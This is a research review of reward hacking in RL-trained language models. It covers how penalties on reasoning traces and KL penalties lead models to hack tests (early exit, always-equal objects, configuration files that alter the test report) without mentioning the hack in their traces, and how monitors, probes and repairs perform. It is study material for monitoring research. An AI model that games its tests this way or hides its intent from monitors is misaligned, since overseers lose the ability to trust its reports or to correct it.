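Outcome-only training more than doubles the number of hacks but doesn't change the verbalization rate, because hacks earn the same reward whether or not the response mentions them. Training with the penalty produces far fewer hacks and far more honest solutions, as in Baker and colleagues' experiment, but also more unmentioned hacks than outcome-only training. If training with the penalty continues, the mentioned hacks disappear and one response in five is an unmentioned hack. The final share of unmentioned hacks depends heavily on how hard the problems are. If only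 5 of the original responses had been honest passes instead of 80, unmentioned hacks would end up as four fifths of all responses.

A real model produces all its responses from the same weights, so penalizing some of them changes others too. The penalty may teach the model to hack less in general, which is what the developer wants, or to avoid writing about tests at all.

In a 2026 OpenAI post on how well reasoning models can control what they write in their traces, Korbak, Carroll and Baker judge that this ability is unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at present. They add that a model with little such control could still become hard to monitor if training put direct pressure on its traces.

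If selection is responsible, it should matter whether a monitor's misses follow a pattern. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B on programming problems where the model could overwrite the function that ran its tests. The model wrote no reasoning trace, so the monitors judged its output or read its internal activations. The researchers also simulated monitors by flipping some of the true labels at random.

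Simulated monitors with accuracies of 70% and 90% suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. A simulated monitor misses hacks at random, so no kind of hack is more likely than another to escape detection and be reinforced by training. With the 90% monitor, genuine attempts earned a higher expected reward (about 1.25) than hacks (0.8). A real monitor tends to miss the same kinds of hack repeatedly. Those hacks keep their full reward, and the monitor's average accuracy before training is a poor predictor of its performance once they spread.

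### Repetitions on open models

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments on models with public weights. In the programming task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was given two tests and earned reward for passing them, while a third, hidden test checked whether the program worked more generally. Brief fine-tuning on examples of test hacking ensured that the model would try it. A second copy of the same base model judged the traces, and its verdict formed part of the reward.

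Hacking fell for about the first 400 of 1,500 steps, then returned while the monitor's accuracy dropped. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, cheating instead started low and rose, but both experiments ended the same way.

On two other tasks, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply even when the reward ignored the trace, which Baker and colleagues' unpenalized run would not lead one to expect. One task consisted of hard math problems whose grader also accepted any negative number, and the system prompt hinted at this. In the other, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder translated theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The grader checked only whether the translation compiled, so a trivial statement unrelated to the theorem could pass. On both tasks, a penalty made the drop in accuracy worse and slowed the spread of hacking but did not stop it.

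The difference may come from how much planning the hacks need, since editing tests often takes several steps and giving a negative number takes none. The rise in openness that Baker and colleagues saw is therefore not a general effect of outcome-based training.

Anwar and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between trace and output, which measures how much the trace helps to predict the output once the prompt is known. GRPO already produces a group of responses to each problem, so they could estimate it for each response *i* as

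log P(output *i* | trace *i*) − log(average over the group's traces *k* of P(output *i* | trace *k*)).

If the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and an average probability of 0.2 across all 16 traces in the group, the estimate is log 4, or about 1.4. If the output is equally likely after all 16 traces, the estimate is zero.

When monitor accuracy dropped on the math and Lean tasks, mutual information dropped too, although the two were only weakly related on the Lean task. This pattern should appear if the hack has become a reflex that occurs whatever the trace contains, but it would also appear if the model's answers lost their variety. For example, if a model answers every problem with −1, the trace can't improve a prediction of the answer, even if it explains exactly why the model chose −1. The model may also have had no reasoning about the hack to compress, because the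 hint was in the prompt.

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026) also reproduced obfuscated reward hacking on open models, in one task with an honest solution and another where only hacking could earn reward. It trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the network's internal activations recorded while the model wrote its trace. The probes still had high recall after the trace monitor had stopped catching the hacks. The activations therefore contained information about the coming hack before the answer began, which suggests that the hack did not arise only at the moment of answering. This does not establish that the model was deliberating or meant to hide anything, because an automatic decision to hack could also have left a signal that early.

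The traces from the penalized runs don't show why the agent stopped stating its intent to cheat. Baker and colleagues could attribute the change to the penalty because they had set the reward and had a run without the penalty for comparison. Someone who had only the penalized agent's late checkpoints would see hacks with no visible intent, which would also happen if training had compressed hacking into a reflex.

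### Rewards that conflict with the outcome

A reward on the trace does not have to cause this problem. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) propose a framework that sorts such rewards by whether they are aligned with, orthogonal to, or in conflict with the reward on the outcome.

The penalty on stated intent conflicts with the outcome reward. Editing the tests earned outcome reward, but the reasoning that most naturally led to it lost trace reward. An agent could earn both rewards by solving the problem honestly. When that was too hard, it could earn both only by cheating without showing its intent in the trace. A small bonus for ending each trace with a period would be orthogonal to the outcome reward, because it has no bearing on which reasoning leads to a pass. An aligned trace reward would favor the same reasoning as the outcome reward, so the model would lose no reward by writing that reasoning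 down.

The same penalty can fall into different classes in different environments. If the agent cannot edit the tests and has no other exploit, honest work is the only way to pass, and a penalty on talk of cheating does not lower the reward it can earn. To classify a reward correctly, a developer therefore has to know what behavior earns the outcome reward, and this is hard when the grader has an undiscovered flaw.

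Anwar and colleagues tested a more promising trace reward. They kept the monitor's verdict in the reward and added a bonus for high mutual information. A hack cannot earn this bonus if the model would produce it after any trace. The bonus does not require labels for hacking. With it, the model unlearned hacking on the programming task and never started hacking on the math task. On both tasks, the monitor stayed about as accurate as when training directly rewarded traces that led it to the right verdict. On the Lean task, the bonus substantially reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

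Mutual information rewards any link between trace and output, even one that doesn't help a monitor detect hacking. Anwar and colleagues tested whether a model would exploit this by training GPT-OSS-120B on science questions and telling it in the prompt that the grader favored reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of traces that contained the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, although a model judge flagged explicit attempts to game the grader in only about 1% of traces.

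### Weaker pressure from patching and from accidental grading

Baker and colleagues had a related worry about their own frontier run. They never included the monitor's verdict in the reward, but they used its flags to decide which flaws to investigate and close. If a model usually writes about one exploit but not another, the monitor flags the first, the developers close that flaw, and the second keeps earning reward. Over many rounds of patching, the remaining hacks would increasingly be ones the monitor cannot find. Baker and colleagues call this a very slight evolutionary pressure and report that they had not yet found empirical evidence of it.

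When developers patch a flaw, they remove every hack that relies on it, including those the model never mentioned in its traces. Patching therefore selects among different exploits, rather than favoring silent uses of the same exploit over open ones, as a penalty on stated intent can.

In the closest experimental parallel, Wong and colleagues imposed no penalty in some runs and instead dropped flagged responses from the training data. When the monitor was a probe, the model still learned to hack in ways the probe had missed from the start. Dropping responses brought no benefit when the monitor was a language-model judge. But this method leaves the flaw open, so a variant of the same hack can survive where a patch would have removed it. It also discards flagged responses throughout training, so it probably exerts more pressure than occasional patches.

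Later evidence from OpenAI is reassuring but indirect. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) ran a suite of monitorability tests over the course of two of the company's frontier training runs. Scores rose early and changed little after that. Because there were only two runs and no comparison between training with and without patches, the tests could easily have missed a small effect of patching. Other parts of training can also put pressure on the reasoning trace, such as a KL penalty or alignment training after which models write less about their graders.

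OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) disclosed that graders had accidentally evaluated reasoning traces during part of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, despite a policy against this. The company found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it kept the policy.

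Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* is an outside assessment of a draft shared by OpenAI staff. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and wrote that its evidence removed about 80% of the added concern about deploying the affected models. Part of this evidence came from experiments in which reasoning traces were deliberately graded. All but one of these experiments graded more samples this way than the training of any released model had, and the trace properties OpenAI measured did not change substantially.

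Redwood Research's remaining concern is that selection could remove something rare from the model's reasoning traces. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes. If the trace mentioned a goal of seeking power in 0.1% of those, and the grader gave lower scores only there, it would penalize about 15 episodes in every million. In a very large training run, this might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning such goals. The reviewer considered this general kind of suppression plausible but unlikely, at around 3%. The monitorability score would not reveal it, because the rest of the model's reasoning would look the same.

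## A coding model that recognized its exploits more often as training went on

Beigi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems whose tests allowed the same three exploits as Golechha and colleagues' tests: the early exit, the always-equal object and the configuration file that changes the test report. At successive checkpoints, they asked the model about its code. The model became much better at recognizing these exploits as training went on, and it often recognized ones that its traces had left out.

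The prompt contained only the programming problem, not the tests or a description of their flaws. The pass rate on the flawed tests used for the reward rose to 0.86 during training. On the complete tests, it peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while hacks increased to about 65% of responses.

### Reading the trace, asking the model and recording activations

Beigi and colleagues tested whether the model could judge if a program solves the task, predict if it would pass an incomplete set of tests, and explain the exploit when a program passes without solving the task. They measured each ability in three ways.

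For the first measure, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the task, the model's trace and the submitted program, then rated each ability from 0 to 5. They were told to give credit only for what the trace stated or clearly implied, even if the code made the exploit obvious.

For the second, the researchers showed the model a task and a "submitted solution" and asked whether the solution correctly solved the task, whether a limited evaluator would probably accept it, and whether there was a concrete mechanism by which it could pass despite failing the task. The model did not see any test results or its earlier trace. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated these answers too. The researchers asked about the same solutions at every checkpoint, so any change in the answers had to come from the model.

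The third measure used the model's activations at the last token of each question, just before it answered. For each ability, Beigi and colleagues took the average activation before answers that scored at least 4 and subtracted the average before answers that scored at most 1. This gave them a direction in activation space, and they could measure how far the activations at any checkpoint pointed along it. They computed the directions once, at step 200.

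### Recognition came before sustained hacking

The table shows the approximate step at which each ability appeared. For direct questions, this is when the score crossed 0.25.

| Ability | Direct questions | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing whether a solution is correct | 27 | 22 |
| Predicting what the tests accept | 47 | 43 |
| Explaining the exploit | 103 | 96 |

Sustained hacking began at about step 164. About 60 steps earlier, the model could already explain exploits in code it was shown.

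For the score in the first row, the judges gave high marks to clear and well-argued verdicts, whether or not they were right. The score crossed its threshold at step 27, which therefore marks when the model began to give definite verdicts. These were mostly wrong for hacked solutions, and at step 40 the model still called 82% of those solutions correct.

The step numbers are specific to this setup. Across the 325 training runs behind *SimHack*, hacking began at different steps even when the same recipe was repeated, and the starting point also varied with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem. Beigi and colleagues averaged over runs but did not say how many. The 4-to-7-step lead of activations over answers could easily be noise, but the 60-step lead of exploit explanations over hacking is more convincing.

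The answers also helped predict hacking. Beigi and colleagues computed a combined score, equal to the share of the fixed hacked solutions for which the model's answers scored at least 4 on all three abilities. Confident wrong verdicts rarely raise this score, because a model that believes a hack is correct is unlikely to explain how it cheats. Among checkpoints that hacked in fewer than 5% of responses, the hacking rate 20 steps later was 5% for those with the lowest combined scores and 37% for those with the highest. The analysis covered 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began, but many were probably neighbors from the same runs, so they provide far fewer than 200 independent tests.

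### From calling hacks correct to calling them wrong

At step 40, the model called 82% of the fixed set of hacked solutions correct and acknowledged that 11% were wrong. By step 200, it called 14% correct and acknowledged that 74% were wrong. It expressed uncertainty about the rest, most often in the middle of training.

These figures come from the model's judgments of solutions it was given, so they don't measure how often it verbalizes hacking in ordinary responses. A model can recognize a hack in code it is shown and still not mention the exploit in its trace when it writes the same hack itself. All of these solutions were hacks, so a model that had become suspicious of every program would show the same shift.

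Beigi and colleagues show how the model's traces changed on one sorting problem. At step 20, the model sorted the list honestly. At step 40, it returned an object that equals everything and wrote that this ensured equality with the target. By step 80, it expressed doubt that this "truly counts". At step 140, it wrote that the object did not solve the problem but would still pass the tests.

The model describes the exploit in its traces at both step 40 and step 140, but acknowledges that it is an exploit only at step 140, so a count of acknowledgments would rise between the two steps while a count of descriptions would not. A single selected example cannot establish a trend, but this one is consistent with the rise in stated intent that Baker and colleagues found in their unpenalized agent.

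### A third of the recognized exploits were missing from the traces

Beigi and colleagues also asked the model about solutions sampled during training and compared its answers with the traces that had produced those solutions. In about 32.7% of the cases where the model recognized an exploit when asked, that recognition was missing from the trace.

The figure covers only hacks that the model could explain when asked, so the share of all hacks that were silent may be higher than a third. Suppose the model can explain 50 of its 100 hacks, and the traces leave out about a third of those explanations. About 34 traces would then explain the exploit, and 66 would not.

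Part of the gap may also come from traces that mentioned the exploit only briefly. To score 4 for exploit reasoning, a text had to describe a specific mechanism with most of the relevant steps. A good answer to the direct question would do this because the question asked for a mechanism. A trace that said only that the program would exit early might score lower, and would then count as an omission if the comparison used the same cutoff of 4 as the combined score.

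In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) measured silent hacks more directly, using the same three flaws and similar problems. They trained four models for 500 steps and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether the exploit was visible in the trace of each confirmed hack. In some runs, the prompt described the flaws and requested hacking, forbade it or did neither. In others, the prompt did not mention the flaws, but the models had learned about them from synthetic documents before reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of hacks in which the exploit was visible in the trace.

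| Model | Prompt requests hacking | Neutral prompt | Prompt forbids hacking | Documents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 98% | 2% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 99% | 98% | 0% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91% | 20% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99% | 100% | 89% | 0% |

In the documents-only runs, both Qwen models left the exploit out of their traces or disguised it in about 30% of hacks. This is close to the 32.7% that Beigi and colleagues found, but the two figures have different denominators, so the similarity may be a coincidence. The rest of the table shows how much disclosure depends on the model and the prompt, even when the exploits are the same.

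The 7B Qwen model acknowledged 98% of its hacks in its traces under the neutral prompt and none under a prompt that forbade hacking. This difference is hard to explain if the model was silent only because it no longer needed to reason about an easy exploit. A KL penalty can't explain it either, because the runs with descriptions in the prompt did not use one.

The prohibition could still have had this effect even if the model did not intend to hide anything. A model trained to follow instructions seldom writes that it is about to break one, so most of the hacks that training could reinforce under such a prompt would have innocent-looking traces. In some traces, the model even described the exploit as legitimate or as a safeguard, but this could also have been its way of reconciling the hack with the instruction.

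### What a direct question can recover

The model's ability to explain an exploit when asked does not show why its trace left the exploit out. When questioned, the model can reason again with the finished code in front of it, and the wording of the question used by Beigi and colleagues suggests that the evaluator may be flawed. A model that had written an early exit by reflex could then notice for the first time that the tests would never run, and give the same explanation as a model that had deliberately left the exploit out of its trace.

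The model may also have known about the exploits before it used any of them. Hu and colleagues found that the 7B Qwen model could already identify all three as reward hacks before reinforcement learning, when it was given a description of the exploit and two possible answers. The early checkpoints in Beigi and colleagues' study had a harder task, since they had to find the exploit in a whole program and explain it in their own words. Training may therefore have made the model better at applying knowledge it already had. That would help it hack, but it would not mean that the model went through this reasoning each time it hacked.

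This experiment provides little evidence of concealment. The reward depended on the tests, so training did not directly favor traces that left out the exploit. The model also explained exploits when asked, which is slight evidence against a general intention to hide them. However, it was asked about "a submitted solution" and was not told that the code was its own.

A model's frank answers about someone else's code are weak evidence of how it would describe its own. When Hu and colleagues asked the 7B Qwen model in general terms whether exiting before the tests was a hack, it answered yes. When they asked about an exit it was considering for its own solution, it sometimes described the exit as a way to prevent reward hacking. It did so more often after training under a prompt that called hacking a sign of dangerous misalignment.

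A model's failure to disclose an influence when asked is also hard to interpret, because a model can fail to report an influence even when it is written out in its trace. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted reasons into models' traces, such as an instruction to leave Einstein off a list of scientists out of hatred for humans. The models usually left him out, but when asked why across 50 such questions, the three models gave the inserted reason in only 1%, 5% and 18% of cases.

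The disclosure gap could therefore reflect concealment, reflex or neither. The simplest explanation may be that the model had no need to describe the exploit while writing code, and described it when a question called for it. The experiment also gives no sign of compression, since the one published sequence of traces became more explicit over training. Hacks had little time to become routine, because sustained hacking began at about step 164 and the last measurement of the model's judgments was at step 200.

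Beigi and colleagues also do not report whether they used a KL penalty. If they did, the penalty might have removed some mentions of exploits from the traces.

### Activations before the answer

The activations contained information about the exploit before the model began to answer. On held-out examples, the directions separated high-scoring answers from the rest with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They also gave high readings when the trace left out an ability that the answer later showed.

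This evidence is not fully independent of the answers, because the labels came from the answers and the recordings were made just before each one. The recordings show that the model was ready to explain the exploit once asked, but not that the same information was active when it wrote the code. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) recorded activations while models were producing their responses, and could often detect hacking even when the visible text looked harmless or ambiguous. Recordings of this kind are better suited to testing whether a model recognizes an exploit as it writes the code, although a signal during generation may also come from an automatic hack.

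Beigi and colleagues obtained better evidence by removing the three directions from the model's activations, which lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points. Removing random directions had a smaller effect. Coding accuracy in a setting without an evaluator fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. The drop in hacking suggests that the model used information in these directions when it hacked, rather than hacking by reflex.

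But the intervention also reduced the number of programs that passed the flawed tests but only some of the complete ones, and it increased ordinary failures. The directions may therefore carry general information about how to pass tests. Beigi and colleagues see the result as evidence that these abilities are involved in how the model responds to an evaluator. Even if the model uses its knowledge of an exploit when it hacks, that would not show that it is hiding this knowledge.

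Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, looked for signs of deception more directly. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on coding problems where the models could rewrite the tests. They then used pairs of sentences unrelated to coding to derive directions in the models' activations for shortcuts, deception and awareness of evaluation. As hacking spread, activations moved strongly along the shortcut direction, while the other two directions were less strongly and less consistently related to hacking. This is some evidence against deliberate deception in these models, if a direction derived from ordinary sentences can detect deception about code.

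### Recognition remained when hacking stopped

At about step 180, when the model was hacking in 40% of its responses, Beigi and colleagues made several copies of it and continued training them with different rewards. They did not tell the model about the change. One copy's reward was based on the complete tests, which the three exploits could not pass.

The model's hack rate fell from 0.40 to 0.06 within 20 steps and then to 0.03. The combined score from the direct questions stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps, the researchers brought back the flawed tests, and the hack rate rose back to 0.25 within 22 steps. The original model had needed about 164 steps to reach sustained hacking at this level.

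For most of the 80 steps with the accurate reward, the model could explain exploits about as well as before but hardly used them, so recognizing exploits does not always lead to hacking. The combined score would have predicted hacking poorly during this period, since it was high while hacking stayed low. The score seems to measure an ability that the model will use for hacking if the reward favors hacking.

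The model in the experiment could still recognize exploits under questioning when it was hardly using them, so the disclosure gap does not show that this knowledge guided a particular hack. In its 2025 post *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, the nonprofit AI evaluator METR describes a similar combination in more capable models, which exploited flaws in METR's scoring code but disavowed such strategies when asked.

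Beigi and colleagues consider the lasting recognition consistent with the quick return of hacking, but hacking may also have returned quickly for the simpler reason that the retrained model still hacked occasionally. At a hack rate of 3%, about 39% of groups of 16 independent responses contain at least one hack that training can reinforce, compared with fewer than 2% at a rate of 0.1%. The initial rate cannot be the whole explanation in general, since *SimHack* found that models with a higher initial hack rate did not always reach widespread hacking sooner.

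Experiments on other copies of the model give some support to the idea that recognizing exploits helps hacking spread. When the researchers closed two of the three flaws, the model's ability to explain the remaining exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of that exploit did. When they replaced the reward with random numbers in another copy, the combined score fell from 0.74 to about 0.15 over 70 steps, and the rate of responses resembling hacks dropped to between 4% and 7%. But random rewards might also have made the model worse at answering questions in general, so the lower score may not show a specific loss of the ability to recognize exploits.

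The relationship between recognition and hacking also differed among the models Beigi and colleagues trained. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model seldom recognized exploits and hacked in only 8% of its responses. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest combined score in their comparison of model families, at 0.82, but its hack rate of 48% was lower than those of the other instruction-tuned models of similar size. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training partly suppressed hacking but left it able to recognize exploits.

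All of these experiments used programming problems and exploits that the researchers already knew about. A developer who had not yet discovered a flaw would have no set of hacked solutions to ask the model about.

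## How a penalty for drifting from the original model removes exploits from reasoning traces

A hack can disappear from reasoning traces even if no grader or monitor reads them during training. Golechha and colleagues found this in March 2026 while trying to reproduce an Anthropic study. Their models learned to hack with or without a KL penalty, but the traces of models trained with the penalty more often described an honest attempt at the problem. The same three researchers followed up in June with more runs and a proposed mechanism. UK AISI now argues that developers who use a KL penalty are optimizing the reasoning trace, whether or not they mean to.

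### Three hacks that the prompt describes and forbids

The Anthropic study, by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), found that models trained in the company's environments who learned to hack there later misbehaved in unrelated tests, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Golechha and colleagues had no access to Claude's weights or the details of Anthropic's training, so they rebuilt the experiment with four open-weight models: the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B.

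The training problems came from CodeContests, a collection of competition problems, and excluded any that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in a single try. Sonnet scored about 5% on the remaining problems, and the models in training solved fewer than 2% of them, so hacking was almost the only way to pass the tests.

Three hacks could fool the grader: the early exit, the always-equal object and the configuration file that changes the test report. In the main runs, the system prompt contained detailed English descriptions of all three and a request not to use them. In the 7B runs used to compare traces, the prompt also emphasized that the model's reasoning must match its output.

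A response earned 1 point for putting its reasoning between the right tags and 4 points if its program also passed the tests. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. Training used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty by default. The researchers added one and set its strength, β, to 0, 0.005 or 0.02.

All four models learned to hack under most of these settings. In a separate set of runs with the 32B Olmo model, weaker penalties let it learn the hacks faster. In several long runs, the reward collapsed to near zero before the model learned to hack again. These collapses are unexplained, and they make it risky to compare two runs at a single checkpoint.

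### The same hacks with and without the penalty

The March study compared traces at β = 0 and β = 0.02 for both Olmo models. The two 7B runs hacked at similar rates, but the run with the penalty had many more unfaithful traces. Typically, the model worked on an algorithm in its trace and then submitted a hack. Golechha and colleagues did not claim that the penalty caused the difference, since they had only one pair of runs for each model.

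In June, researchers trained the 32B Olmo model from three random seeds, with and without a penalty for drifting from the original model, and kept everything else the same. Unfaithful reasoning traces were consistently more common with the penalty, according to a language-model judge. Without it, the model learned the same hacks and described them in its traces.

By contrast, about 70% of Qwen-2.5-32B's traces were unfaithful even without the KL penalty, and nearly 100% were with it. UK AISI suspects that earlier fine-tuning on correct solutions to similar problems had given the model a habit of writing honest-looking reasoning. There was only one run per setting, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The 70% figure matters more here because it shows that factors other than a KL penalty can keep a hack out of the trace.

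Because of a configuration error in the March study, some models that had learned about the hacks from synthetic documents also received the prompt that described and forbade them. In these runs, the 32B Olmo model hacked without mentioning it, at least according to a keyword count. This was probably another case of silent hacking without a KL penalty, since the document-trained models were not supposed to have one.

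The unfaithfulness rate differs from 100% minus the verbalization rate because the judge also counted a trace as unfaithful if the model discussed hacking and then submitted an honest program. Early in training, when few responses are hacks, these cases could make up much of the unfaithfulness rate. The two measures become nearly equivalent once almost every response is a hack. UK AISI does not report checking the judge against human labels, but if the judge made the same mistakes in both conditions, those mistakes would probably not explain the whole difference between the Olmo runs.

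In March, a keyword count found mentions of hacking in the GPT-OSS models' reasoning traces. The researchers later read the responses and found that the models had learned to write two traces, one after the other, and described the hack in only one of them, while the keyword count covered both. UK AISI attributes the double trace to OpenAI's earlier training of these models and does not think it changes the conclusions. But a monitor that read only the other trace would have missed the hack, so the keyword count overstates how easy these models are to monitor.

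### Why an ordinary trace costs less

A KL penalty compares the probability of each token under the model in training, π, with its probability under the reference model, π_ref. In its simplest form, it acts like an extra reward for each token of

−β log(π/π_ref).

A token that both models consider equally likely costs nothing. One that the trained model considers twice as likely as the reference model does costs 0.69β. For a response with trace *z* and program *o*, the total reward is

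R(*o*) − β log[π(*z*)/π_ref(*z*)] − β log[π(*o* | *z*)/π_ref(*o* | *z*)].

The test reward R depends only on the program. If two traces lead to the same hack equally often, their overall scores differ only because of the penalty, which is usually smaller for a trace that reads like ordinary problem solving.

Suppose β is 0.02 and both traces are 500 tokens long. The log ratio averages 0.10 per token in the trace that describes the hack and 0.02 in the ordinary one. These log ratios are invented for illustration.

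| | Trace describes the hack | Ordinary trace |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for passing the tests | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Penalty on the trace | 0.02 × 500 × 0.10 = 1.0 | 0.02 × 500 × 0.02 = 0.2 |
| Total | 3.0 | 3.8 |

The ordinary trace scores 0.8 higher for the same hack. Both traces score far higher than an honest failure would, so the penalty does little to discourage hacking itself.

In this example, disclosure should survive roughly when writing about the hack raises the chance of passing by more than 20 percentage points, because passing is worth 4 points and writing about the hack adds a penalty of 0.8 (0.8/4 = 0.2). Working out a complicated exploit in the trace might help that much, but writing about an early exit that the prompt has already described probably would not.

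The last term in the formula has the opposite effect, because the reference model would assign the exit command a higher probability after a trace that announces an early exit than after a page about graph algorithms. Suppose the command's total log ratio is 2 after the open trace and 12 after the ordinary one. The penalties on the program are then 0.04 and 0.24, which reduces the ordinary trace's advantage from 0.8 to 0.6. For a longer and stranger hack, this term could be large enough to give the open trace the overall advantage.

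UK AISI sets out what it expects in each case:

| Can the model hack without reasoning about it? | KL penalty | Expected trace |
|---|---|---|
| No | With or without | Describes the hack, because the model needs the reasoning to pass |
| Yes | With | Describes ordinary problem solving |
| Yes | Without | Describes the hack by default, but may drift |

The last row fits Olmo but not Qwen-2.5-32B or the 7B Qwen coding model that Hu and colleagues trained without a KL penalty. The coding model disclosed none of its hacks under a prompt that forbade them. What a model writes by default seems to depend on its earlier training and on the prompt.

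Two measurements from the June runs are consistent with the mechanism. At β = 0.02, the penalty made up only about 2% to 3% of the training loss, but UK AISI cites work by Vassoyan and colleagues (2025) in which a contribution of 1% was enough to constrain what a model explored. Divergence from the reference model on reasoning tokens was much lower in a run with unfaithful traces than in one that rewarded faithful ones. This second result can't by itself identify the penalty as the cause, because ordinary-looking traces are close to the reference model whatever caused them. A habit from earlier fine-tuning would produce low divergence too.

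### The version of the penalty inside GRPO

The calculation above treats the penalty as part of the reward. GRPO instead adds it directly to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, and UK AISI's runs did the same. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two versions are not equivalent. When training uses fresh samples from the current model, putting the log ratio in the reward gives the correct gradient for the intended penalty. GRPO's version estimates the size of the divergence correctly but gives a biased gradient.

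GRPO's estimate for each token is *r* − 1 − log *r*, where *r* is π_ref/π. On average, the resulting update is equivalent to giving that token a reward of −β(1 − *r*) instead of β log *r*. The two rewards are close when the models nearly agree. They differ greatly for a token with a probability of 0.9 under the trained model and 0.001 under the reference model, where −log *r* is about 6.8 and 1 − *r* is just under 1. GRPO therefore pushes down the most unusual words, such as the first mention of a plan to exit early, much less than the simple formula β log *r* implies.

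GRPO's version also adjusts each token only for its own divergence. A trace gets no direct credit for making the later exit command less surprising, so the effect that reduced the ordinary trace's advantage from 0.8 to 0.6 largely disappears. The penalty still pushes the trace in the same direction, but the 0.8 is not an estimate for the actual runs. UK AISI thinks its mixture of DAPO and GRPO does not significantly change the interpretation.

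Shah and colleagues measured accuracy and training stability but did not measure disclosure. They found that the unbiased version performed better on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. If developers switch to it for that reason, the penalty on unusual reasoning could become stronger at the same β.

### Memorized hacks and hidden reasoning

The same three hacks worked on every problem, so the models may have memorized them. UK AISI doubts that this explains why the penalized models don't describe the hacks in their reasoning, because the Olmo models trained without a penalty learned the same hacks and still described them. That is a good argument that memorization isn't the whole explanation. But the penalty can remove the description without losing much reward only if the model can carry out the hack without describing it, which it can do with a memorized hack. Memorization could therefore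 be what allows the penalty to have this effect.

Another possibility is that the model works out the hack internally, without needing the trace. UK AISI considers this less likely for two reasons. It would expect a model that reasons internally about hacking to misbehave more in other settings, and the models that left the hack out of their traces did not. Disclosure also partly returned when the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, which suggests the model still had some tendency to write about the hack. The first reason depends on an untested assumption about how misbehavior spreads. The second is stronger, but a model could tend to write about a hack without needing to do so to work it out.

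### Sparing the trace, or rewarding disclosure

Removing the KL penalty is the most obvious remedy, but the model might then start producing text that people cannot read. UK AISI tried two alternatives.

In the first, the penalty covered only the program, not the reasoning, and roughly halved the rate of unfaithful traces, to about 50%. (One sentence in the post reverses which part was penalized, but the heading, caption and summary match the description here.)

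The penalty no longer covered the trace, so the remaining half needs an explanation. The same weights produce both parts of the response, so keeping the program close to the reference model may also affect the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports a similar effect from a different kind of pressure. When training rewarded safe-looking outputs, the traces could also come to look safe, even though the monitor never read them. The model's habit of writing honest solutions may account for some of the rest. Removing a penalty on disclosure also does not reward the model for disclosing.

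For the second remedy, UK AISI kept the KL penalty and subtracted 0.5 points whenever the judge found that the trace did not match the output. The traces became almost completely faithful. In the invented example, a deduction of 0.5 would not overcome the ordinary trace's advantage of 0.8, but the real advantage may have been smaller, or GRPO may have magnified the deduction when it rescaled rewards within each group.

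The same judge supplied this reward and measured the result, so the model may have partly learned to write what this judge accepts. The model cannot earn the reward by confessing every time, because a confession followed by an honest program also counts as unfaithful. But once it hacks on nearly every problem, a stock confession would nearly always be correct. UK AISI is unsure whether optimizing for faithfulness would harm monitoring.

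A third approach repairs the traces after training. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) use their mutual-information reward, which favors traces that help predict the output, in a separate training stage. They also penalize the model when its output after a given trace drifts from what the original model would produce after the same trace. This penalty applies only to output tokens, so it leaves the model free to change its reasoning but discourages it from giving old words a new private meaning.

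They tested the method on a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model that had learned to hack programming tests while evading a trace monitor:

| | Before repair | Mutual information only | With the limit on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that hack | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Responses that solve the problem | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Hacks that the monitor flags | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| Other responses wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

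With the full method, unflagged hacks fell from about 85% of all responses to about 17%, mostly because there was less hacking. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks. These traces had stopped mentioning hacks under pressure from a monitor, and Anwar and colleagues did not test the method on traces that a KL penalty had changed.

### Higher misalignment scores in the models that disclosed

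In UK AISI's tests of emergent misalignment, the models that described their hacks had a misalignment rate about three times as high as those that hid them behind ordinary reasoning. The tests included opportunities to disrupt a monitor and to frame a colleague.

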